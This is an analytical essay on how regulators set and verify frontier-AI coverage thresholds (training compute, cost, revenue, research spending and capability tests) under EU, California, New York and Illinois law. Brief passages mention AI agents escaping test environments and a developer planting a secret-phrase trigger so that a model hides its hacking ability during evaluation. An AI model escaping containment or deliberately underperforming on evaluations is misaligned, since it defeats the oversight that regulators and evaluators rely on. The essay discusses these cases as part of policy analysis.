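A reported total can be wrong because training compute is hard to estimate. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin, but expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A provider whose careful estimate was wrong has a good defence against a fine, but not against the stricter duties. If it kept no record of its assumptions, it will struggle to show that it took care.

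A provider can also choose the method that gives a lower figure. Suppose a calculation from the model's design gives 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and one from chip records gives 1.05 × 10^25. Each is within 30% of the other, but only the higher figure triggers the presumption. The guidelines require the provider's "best judgement", and a provider that made both calculations and used the lower one only for its legal effect would not be giving it. But the Commission would have to prove what the provider believed, so it would do better to ask for every estimate the provider made.

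The Commission could also narrow the choice of measurement methods. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt a delegated act on these methods to make providers' documentation comparable and verifiable.

The case for a fine is clearest when a provider deliberately misreports its compute. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests. A provider that knowingly understates its compute to avoid notifying also breaches its duty to notify, so the Commission can fine it even without having asked for the figure.

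### Checking a reported figure

Suppose a provider claims that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its records show 7 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the H100's usual maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second, those chips could have performed

7 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The reported figure implies that the chips ran at 32% of their peak speed. At just over 40%, the total would have passed 10^25 operations. Both rates are plausible, and the Commission assumes 50% in its examples. The total also depends on the type of arithmetic, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second in a less precise 8-bit format.

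Training logs avoid both problems if they record how fast the model processed its data. The usual formula gives 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a model of this size. The reported total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 530 tokens per second for each chip, while a total of 10^25 implies about 660. The regulator can also check the number of training tokens, which would be 13.3 trillion for the reported total and 16.7 trillion for 10^25.

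Some of this information should already exist, because the Act requires technical documentation that covers the amount of training data, training compute, training time and energy consumption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 7 million hours would use at most 4.9 gigawatt-hours, plus the energy for cooling and other equipment. If the provider reported 12 gigawatt-hours, the regulator should ask what else the chips were doing. Energy use is better evidence of running time than of operations, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power.

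Cloud bills are useful because they come from another company. They show how many chip-hours a developer bought, but usually not which model it trained with them. A bill for 15 million hours wouldn't disprove a developer's report that it used 7 million to train a model, because the rest may have gone into failed experiments, which the Commission doesn't count. To check how the developer divided the hours, the regulator would need records of individual computing jobs. A company that owns its data centres has no such bills, although its chip purchases limit how much computing it could have done.

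Outside estimates are most useful for deciding whom to question. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate of 8 × 10^24 is compatible with actual compute from about 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and the error for a particular model can be larger. An outside estimate six times the reported figure would justify a request for records, but it wouldn't prove that the provider had lied.

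Two methods of estimating compute can disagree without any dishonesty, as one of the Commission's examples shows. Its guidelines describe an unnamed language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Assuming the chips ran at 50% of maximum speed, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the formula based on parameters and tokens, a model that small would need about 110 trillion tokens to reach this total, three times the largest amount given for any other model in the annex.

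The guidelines don't mention the discrepancy. The chips may have run far more slowly than the Commission assumed, or the hours may include other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. A regulator that found a similar discrepancy in a provider's records should ask for an explanation before suspecting a false report.

### Research on verifying training runs

Most of these checks use records that the developer keeps and could alter. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would depend less on trust. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chips' memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors that the run had produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile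 large numbers of them.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for an undeclared run. If inspectors pick 44 at random, the chance that at least one was used in that run is 1 − 0.9^44, or about 99%. This works only if the inspectors know about all 100,000 chips and each chip has kept a usable snapshot.

No one seems to have publicly demonstrated the whole system on a frontier training run. Shavit's design depends on a practical way to prove that a particular training process produced particular weights, which was still a research problem when he proposed the design. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because much of its computation goes into generating answers, which looks very similar to ordinary use of a model.

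A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how to verify declared and undeclared training runs, the need for standard measurement methods, and the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs. The regulator has a figure to test when a run is declared, but it must first discover an undeclared run, for example by monitoring large computing clusters or from an employee's report.

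### The Commission's powers to investigate

For now, the European Commission relies mainly on its legal powers to check reported compute. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That should include chip records and training logs, because they show whether the provider had to notify the Commission. A provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say.

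The Commission has to use this power actively, because under the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, providers give the AI Office the information meant for it only on request. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are systemic-risk models. A provider that wrongly places an open-source model below 10^25 FLOP may therefore also believe it has no documentation to prepare. The Commission can still ask for the underlying records, but they may be incomplete.

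If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board and then evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The article doesn't mention visits to data centres or access to computing records. An expert with full access to a model could count its parameters, but not the tokens used to train it.

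Mondaq describes a separate power, in Article 75a, to inspect premises and interview people. The power covers certain AI systems, such as those built by the company that developed the underlying model, so the Commission could not safely rely on it to investigate how a model was trained.

The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Such tests could reveal a model that is surprisingly capable for its reported compute. The provider could reply, perhaps correctly, that it had found a more efficient way to train.

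The Commission's first formal requests, in August 2026, were about safety and copyright. Mondaq's account of them doesn't mention training compute. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), by early November the companies had answered the safety questions, and the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments.

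Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other outlets that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. An understated compute figure would be harder to discover than these incidents, because there is no victim to complain.

### Companies that say they are not covered

Penalties for false reports do little if a company can avoid them by denying that the law applies to it. The three laws differ considerably on this point. California's penalties are in SB 53, and New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the state's RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

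| Enforcer | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Any provider of a general-purpose AI model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California attorney general | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York attorney general | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
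| New York's new AI office | Anyone who breaks the rules on filing a disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs |

The EU's penalties have the broadest scope because they apply to providers of all general-purpose models. A provider that claims its model is below 10^25 FLOP must still answer the Commission truthfully. If it has a turnover of €10 billion, a false answer could cost it up to €300 million. The Commission would have more trouble with a company that denied having a general-purpose model on the EU market. Article 91 applies to providers of such models, so the Commission might first have to establish from other evidence that the company was a provider.

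In California, the attorney general would have to prove in court that the company had exceeded both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue before it could be held liable for failing to publish the required documents. SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to demand compute records, so the attorney general would have to investigate under more general powers. If the company had trained a frontier model but its revenue was below $500 million, the penalty section would not apply to it.

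California also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large frontier developers may not misrepresent their compliance with their own safety frameworks either. A false compute figure isn't clearly a statement about any of these subjects. New York's prohibition is almost identical.

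New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the contents, which include the company's identity, owners and contacts but no compute figure. The office could require one, since the law lets it decide what the statement must contain. But a company that denies being covered won't file a statement.

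The daily penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing. The law doesn't define "large frontier model", and only large frontier developers have to file, so the office would still have to show that the company was a large frontier developer. Even then, the penalty for a full year without filing would be about $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered. Publicity may be a better deterrent, because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, and competitors and journalists can see who is missing.

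When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify coverage. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify because the best evidence is in the developer's own logs.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator about a training run that is missing from the documents the regulator has received. The engineers who run the computing clusters and the staff who pay for them are the most likely to know the true compute figure. California's special protections for AI whistleblowers may not cover either group, because they apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

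An employee in this group who has reasonable cause to believe that SB 53 has been violated may tell the attorney general or a federal authority. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. These protections bind only frontier developers, so a company that denied being one could also dispute that they apply. California's general whistleblower law, which does not depend on the employer's compute, still protects other employees.

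New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Morrison Foerster notes. The European Commission has opened a whistleblower tool for suspected breaches of the AI Act and a channel for companies that build products on other providers' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Those companies can see how well a model performs but rarely how its provider trained it, so a tip from an engineer would usually be more useful for checking a compute figure, especially if the engineer identified which logs the Commission should request.

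## Training cost and company revenue as thresholds

Training compute is hard to check partly because, unlike spending and revenue, it doesn't appear in a company's accounts. American legislators have added financial conditions to the 10^26 threshold. They first used the cost of training a model, then switched to the revenue of the company that trained it.

### SB 1047 and the cost of training

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, at first used only compute to decide which models it covered. Critics objected that it would cover far more than frontier models as computation became cheaper. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a later amendment added a training-cost condition to reduce this problem.

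In its final form, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The developer had to make a reasonable assessment of these costs, valuing the computation at the average market price of cloud computing when training began rather than at what it had actually paid. Salaries and the cost of data did not count. A market price puts all developers on the same footing, whether they own their chips or rent them at a discount from a business partner. It also lets a developer work out before training starts whether its model will exceed the threshold.

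Suppose a developer performs 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the chips average 40% of that speed. The run takes

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. At $1.40 an hour, it costs $98 million, which is below the threshold. A developer that started the run at the higher price would have a covered model, while one that started an identical run after the price fell would not.

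Falling prices can have this effect quickly. If the computation available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, a $140 million run costs $100 million about a year later. If such a run instead cost about $70 million, their own optimistic estimate, a model just over the compute threshold would have been exempt from the start.

In effect, the cost condition would have raised the compute threshold once computation became cheap enough. Under the assumptions above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations at $2 an hour, so any model above the 10^26 threshold would also meet the cost condition. Below about $1.42 an hour, a model could exceed 10^26 operations but cost too little to be covered. At 70 cents, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

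As chips get cheaper, a fixed training-cost threshold allows more compute before a model is covered. This is useful if the law is meant to follow the frontier, where developers keep spending more. It is harder to defend if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, because cheaper chips don't make a model safer, and more efficient training methods are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

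The cost condition for fine-tuned models would have mattered much less. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, more than four times the required $10 million. The condition would have exempted models that met the compute condition only if the price fell below 48 cents an hour.

### Problems with measuring cost

A cost threshold can favour the more efficient of two developers with identical models. At $1.40 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs $98 million if the chips average 40% of their maximum speed. If they average 30%, the run takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs $131 million. Only the second developer exceeds the threshold, although its model is no more capable.

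The average market price is also open to argument. Cloud companies charge different rates for different chips, and less per hour to customers who commit to several years. A developer might reasonably average the prices in long-term contracts, while the state averages the rates for hourly rental. In the example, a difference of a few cents an hour would decide whether the law applied. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that monetary cost was difficult to calibrate across developers, in a passage that California's legislative staff later quoted.

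SB 1047 also capped some penalties at a percentage of the training cost. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis of the bill that followed, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers could have faced penalties of up to 10% of the compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a $140 million run, those maximums would have been $14 million and $42 million. A developer would therefore have had an incentive to choose a low estimate, which could take the model out of the law or, failing that, reduce the fine.

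Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for broader reasons. He wrote in his veto message, which the committee reproduces, that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The cost condition could not have helped with that problem, because a model had to meet both conditions to be covered and adding this one could only exempt models.

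### New York's first version

New York used cost more extensively in the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. As signed, the act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. Like SB 1047, the act valued compute at market prices.

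The distillation clause covered models far below the ordinary compute threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour and 40% of maximum speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of that threshold. The clause directly addressed the problem of small models that learn from large ones, but the state would have had to prove which model the small one was distilled from.

The clause mainly extended the law to smaller models from developers it already covered, and did less to bring in small companies. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on it, so the developer threshold made a difference only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled. A company that distilled models at $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to pass $100 million.

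New York amended the law in March 2026, before its duties began to apply. The amendment replaced the cost thresholds with California's $500 million revenue threshold and removed the distillation clause. Some later summaries still describe the old version. For example, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York requires more than $100 million in compute costs. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the three states "materially identical", which fits the amended law.

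### How California arrived at $500 million

SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, also began with compute as its only threshold. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed applying it only to developers with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The committee wanted to avoid unduly burdening start-ups and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules.

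By September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis gives no evidence that a company with $500 million in revenue presents more danger than one with $100 million, or is much better able to comply.

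The same changes introduced lighter duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, so the final law imposes the full duties on fewer developers but also covers some that the July proposal left out. Under that proposal, a developer with $200 million in revenue would have owed all the duties, and one with $50 million would have owed none. Both now owe only the lighter duties.

Under the enacted California law, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI or from California. The law has no rule on whether sales between affiliates count, which could matter for a laboratory that sells mainly to its parent company. If a laboratory sells $250 million of services to its parent and the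 group sells $300 million to outsiders, the total is $550 million if the sales to the parent count and $300 million if they don't.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for New York's amended law and most of the Illinois law. The Illinois requirements for a published safety framework and an independent audit begin on 1 January 2028.

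Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, with almost the same rule on affiliates. Unlike SB 53, it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Illinois could therefore add together the compute of two companies that plan a model jointly and divide the training run between them. The state would have to show that the companies acted together, so the definition wouldn't apply to a company that independently continued training someone else's published model.

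### Duties below the revenue threshold

California and Illinois divide their duties between the two tiers in almost the same way.

| Duty | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | Basic information only | Basic information and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in Illinois | Same |
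| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and about compliance with its safety framework |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers or violations | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | No | Illinois only |
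| File an annual disclosure statement and help pay for administration | No | Illinois only |

The basic report contains little about safety. It gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A small developer could publish all of this without testing the model for dangerous capabilities.

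Incident reports are more useful because they can alert the state to a problem with a small company's model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But critical safety incidents mostly involve harm that has already happened, so having to report them does little to make a developer look for dangers in advance.

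The civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, which further weakens the lower tier's duties. Employees can still enforce their own protections to some extent. In California, an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees, and a court can order a developer of any size to stop retaliating.

### Three companies at the revenue threshold

Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. Money from investors isn't ordinarily revenue, so the laboratory is in the lower tier. It must publish the basic report when it makes the model available to others, but not while it uses the model only for its own research.

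The model would cost about $420 million to train at $2 an hour, so both SB 1047 and New York's first version would have covered it. Switching from cost to revenue removes most of the duties for this kind of laboratory. A laboratory with few customers has little revenue, but the cost of its training run shows that it had money to spend. If the purpose is to spare companies that can't afford to comply, a laboratory that has just spent $420 million on computation has a weak claim to an exemption.

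A developer with enough cash might cross SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold on interest alone. At 4% interest, $13 billion would earn $520 million a year. SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue, so the state could argue that interest counts. The developer would probably reply that the legislature meant income from selling goods and services.

A second laboratory has an identical model and no sales, but belongs to a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue. The laboratory is a large frontier developer because the chain is its affiliate, and the full duties fall on the laboratory rather than the chain. The rule makes sense because the parent can pay for compliance, and it stops a rich company from avoiding the law by putting its research in a subsidiary.

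The result changes if the chain keeps only 30% of the laboratory and other investors buy the rest. Neither California nor Illinois defines "control" by a percentage. A 30% owner that can appoint most of the board probably has control, while one with no such rights probably doesn't, even if it supplies all the laboratory's chips. A laboratory can therefore depend heavily on a large technology company without adding that company's revenue to its own.

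It is also unclear when a takeover changes a laboratory's tier. If the chain bought an independent laboratory in July, the state could argue that the laboratory, "together with its affiliates", had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, so the full duties would begin immediately. The laboratory could argue that the chain wasn't its affiliate during that year, which would postpone the duties until January. The state's reading suits the law's purpose better, because the laboratory can use its new parent's money from the first day.

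A third company has $300 million in revenue in 2026 and releases a frontier model in May 2027. The model sells well, and the company's 2027 revenue reaches $900 million. The company stays in the lower tier until the end of the year because the laws count only revenue from the preceding calendar year. The full duties apply from 1 January 2028, nearly eight months after the release.

On that day, the company needs a safety framework that covers its frontier models, including the one already on sale. But it doesn't have to add risk summaries to the report it published in May, because that duty applies only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The public may never see a summary of the risks the model posed while it was gaining most of its users.

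California gives a company no extra time after it first exceeds the revenue threshold, so this company would have to prepare during 2027. Illinois allows 90 days, until 31 March 2028, before the audit requirement applies. The company could also delay all these obligations by a year if it kept its 2027 revenue below $500 million, for example by postponing some sales until January. A company with revenue of $510 million might manage that, but one with $900 million would have to give up a lot of business.

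The preceding-year rule makes it clear throughout each calendar year whether a company is in the upper tier. It is less helpful for planning a training run that may take months and a release the next year, because a developer can estimate its compute much more reliably than its future sales. A company whose revenue falls to $450 million leaves the upper tier the following January, even if its model is still widely used.

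Revenue still has some use as a criterion despite these cases, because a company can usually check its total from records it already keeps, and outsiders can check it if the company publishes its accounts. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature acknowledges the gap, stating that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. It also requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the aim that "large" should mean well-resourced, though revenue is a poor measure of resources for a laboratory funded mainly by investment.

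### The case for regulating the firm

The revenue thresholds apply only to frontier developers, so they still depend on a model. Many proposals likewise start from a distinct category for the most advanced AI systems. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) describes the need for such a category as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed.

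In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies at the frontier, regardless of how much compute any particular model used. They count five to ten such companies in the United States and call this approach entity-based regulation. Their proposal concerns the general structure of the law and leaves open how strict its duties should be.

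Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability, partly because of reasoning methods and smaller models, and they expect it to become harder to define. For example, a model above the threshold might discover a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. They ask whether the second model should count because a covered model contributed to it, and what should happen if human researchers contributed too. A legislature could answer these questions, but it wouldn't need to if the rule were based on the company.

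Their more distinctive argument is that some dangers don't come from a single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from theft by a foreign government. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous release. Rules that apply only to the testing and release of models would not cover any of these.

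Models can also be more dangerous together. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a powerful autonomous model without knowledge of certain dangerous biological data, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the first could draw on the second's knowledge. A law that applied only to the first model could miss this danger, while one that covered the company could require it to assess how its models work together.

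Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with how American law regulates banks and medicines. It often regulates financial institutions as a whole, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines mainly one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug more dangerous. They argue that AI is closer to banking, since developers continually change their systems and face new attacks on them.

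The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own computers and updates every few weeks, but less well for an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer's later procedures have little effect on how safe those copies are, so releasing an open-weight model is more like selling a medicine.

Regulating the company would also make it less important to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Instead of publishing a report for each new model, a company could report at regular intervals on any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also report before a major decision, whether it called that decision a new release or an update. Someone would still have to determine which decisions were major.

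SB 53 already takes much of this approach. Its safety framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, as well as testing before release. The main difference is that SB 53's trigger depends on the computation used to train an individual model. A company that spent billions on AI but never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would remain outside the law, even if it combined hundreds of smaller models into a powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law with a model-based trigger and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

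### Research spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the preceding calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must be expressly or foreseeably aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and match or surpass typical human reasoning. They offer the figure only as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could count spending on compute alone, or combine several measures.

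Under this trigger, the law would cover the laboratory without sales as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. It would probably cover the company with a successful new model before the model's release, because research spending comes before revenue. It would not cover the supermarket chain's laboratory if the laboratory's annual research budget was only $600 million, whatever the size of its parent.

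Anthropic's framework would also cover the first laboratory, and it would cover the company with the successful model once that company's AI revenue or research spending was high enough. But it would keep the compute condition that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to make less important.

A laboratory's annual spending depends on how the law counts the cost of chips. Suppose a laboratory buys $3 billion of chips that it will use for five years, and spends another $300 million a year on staff. If the law counts purchases when they are made, the laboratory spends $3.3 billion in the first year and $300 million in each of the next four. If the law spreads the cost of the chips evenly over five years, the laboratory spends $900 million a year and never reaches $1 billion. The sample text uses only the word "spent", which doesn't settle which method applies. A legislature could solve this by valuing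 the computation used each year at market prices, as SB 1047 did, but people would then argue about market prices again.

Defining which research counts is another weakness. A technology company with an AI budget of $1.4 billion might say that $500 million went into recommending videos and recognising speech, which would leave $900 million. But engineers often work on both specialised products and general models, and a general model may later improve a specialised product. The company's published accounts would rarely resolve the question, because they don't normally report spending in those categories. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism that compute needs an intricate definition also applies to research spending.

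They expect a trigger based on companies to need changing less often than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the technology. That is probably true of which companies are leading, but their spending can rise quickly. If training compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys twice as much every 2.1 years, the cost of training grows by a factor of about

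4 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 2.9

a year. It would increase tenfold in about 26 months, compared with 20 months for compute. Research budgets include much more than training and may grow more slowly, but the example suggests that a dollar threshold also needs regular revision.

### Evasion and under-inclusion

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves consider two objections. The first is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none spends more than $1 billion. They reply that American law has long dealt with similar tricks. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat connected businesses as a single employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that splitting one up would be obvious.

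This works well against crude evasion, but a company needs to know whether the law covers it before it acts, and a court might take years to decide whether several subsidiaries were really one business. The sample text has no rule on affiliates, so a legislature that used it should add one like SB 53's. That rule would also cover the supermarket chain's laboratory if other parts of the group spent enough on the same kind of research.

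The second objection is under-inclusion. Dangerous capabilities may spread until companies well behind the frontier can train models that help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the leading companies would still present special risks and need their own rules. They suggest that a second set of rules might work for the other companies if there were only a few. If there were many, society might have to restrict the use and possession of powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

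The problem may arise soon, at least for cyber attacks, because open-weight models closely follow the best closed ones on Epoch AI's cyber index. A company below any spending threshold can download an open-weight model and adapt it cheaply. Regulating the largest developers would help governments learn about a dangerous capability early, but governments would need another way to deal with it once smaller companies had it too.

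## Capability tests and combined tests

Training compute, cost and revenue are indirect signs that a model might be dangerous. A law could instead cover models based on how well they do on a test. The AI Act partly does this by putting models with high-impact capabilities in its strictest class, whatever their training compute. But it doesn't specify a test or a score, so developers can't look up whether their models qualify.

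### A named test and a pass mark

A capability threshold can work like a fixed compute threshold only if the law specifies an evaluation, a pass mark, an evaluator and a date. For example, a statute might cover any model that solves at least 40% of the tasks in the 2027 edition of a hacking test, run by a government institute within 30 days of the end of training. Developers would prefer their models to fail such a test, because passing brings legal duties.

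If the statute names no evaluator, developers will test their own models and decide whether the law applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that such a policy may achieve little, citing earlier AI rules in New York under which many companies concluded they had nothing to report.

The pass mark is the hardest part to justify. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting from the risk that society is willing to accept, such as a small increase in the chance of a cyber attack that causes a given amount of damage. A regulator would then work out how a model could contribute to an attack and how skilled it would have to be for the risk to become too high. This would give the regulator a reason for choosing a particular pass mark, but estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that it would still be guessing how much danger a score of 40% represents.

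Chance also affects the result near the pass mark. If the test has 100 tasks and a model's true success rate is 37%, the model will score 40 or more about 30% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, it will reach 40% only about 3% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 43% has about a 24% chance of scoring below 40 on 100 tasks. If its developer can run the model on three versions of the test and report only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 56%.

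Despite these difficulties, a capability threshold has advantages. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than the risk itself. A test can identify a dangerous small model whether its ability came from distillation, better data or extra post-training, so nobody has to argue about which operations count towards a compute total. Outsiders with access to the model may also be able to repeat the test, while checking a compute figure requires the developer's records.

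### Late results and movable scores

The result of a capability test comes late. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, Belfield (2024) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. By then, someone may have stolen the model or used it to cause harm, and it is too late for the developer to follow some rules, such as those on collecting training data.

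The score also depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. A model may solve many more tasks if it can run the code it writes and correct its mistakes. More attempts can also raise the score. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each task would score about 10% with one attempt per task, far below the 40% threshold, but about 41% with five independent attempts, just enough for the law to cover it.

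The law or the evaluator has to specify the tools, number of attempts and computation allowed for each task. Users may later find better methods, so a model that fails at release could pass a year later without further training. The law would need to provide for retesting and specify whether the developer has duties when someone else discovered the improvement.

A developer can also lower the score on purpose. It might give the institute poor instructions for using the model, or train the model to fail at hacking unless the user enters a secret phrase. Unlike cutting training compute, hiding one ability may require the developer to give up almost nothing.

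Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model that is excellent at ordinary programming but very poor at finding security flaws. The developer may have removed dangerous knowledge, or the model's ability may be hidden. Retraining a copy of the model on a few hacking tasks would help show which is true. If its score rises sharply after very little training, the model probably had the ability all along.

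Safety training raises a similar question, because a model that refuses every hacking request scores zero on a hacking test. If the model is open-weight, the institute should test a version that doesn't refuse, since users can train the refusals out of their own copies. Refusals offer more protection when a model is available only through the developer's service, but they are still a safeguard, and under the Commission's guidelines, with good reason, safeguards don't exempt a model.

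Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best small-model score on the Open LLM Leaderboard roughly doubled in two years. Another two years at that rate would take it past 100%, so the test would become saturated before then, with most good models scoring close to the maximum.

Saturation matters less if the pass mark represents a fixed level of danger. A score of 40% indicates the same skill even when every new model reaches it, although the law then covers them all. But if the law is meant to single out the most advanced models, a saturated test is nearly useless, because the best model might score 99% and a model a year behind it 97%. The regulator could adopt a harder test, but it would have to choose a new pass mark and run both tests on the same models to compare the two scales.

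### Combining compute with other criteria

A legislature can combine two criteria by requiring a model to meet both, as California's SB 1047 did with compute and cost, or by requiring it to meet either one. Compared with using the first criterion alone, requiring both can only narrow coverage, and accepting either can only widen it. A staged test uses compute to decide which models must be evaluated, then uses the evaluation results to decide which of those models are subject to the full duties.

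Suppose there are 20 models, five of them dangerous. Eight exceed the compute threshold, including three dangerous ones. Five of those eight also exceed a cost threshold, including two dangerous ones. A capability test given to all 20 would identify four of the five dangerous models, missing one above the compute threshold. It would also wrongly flag two harmless models, one above the compute threshold and one below it.

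| Rule | Models tested | Models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Compute and cost | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability alone | 20 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Compute or capability | 12 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
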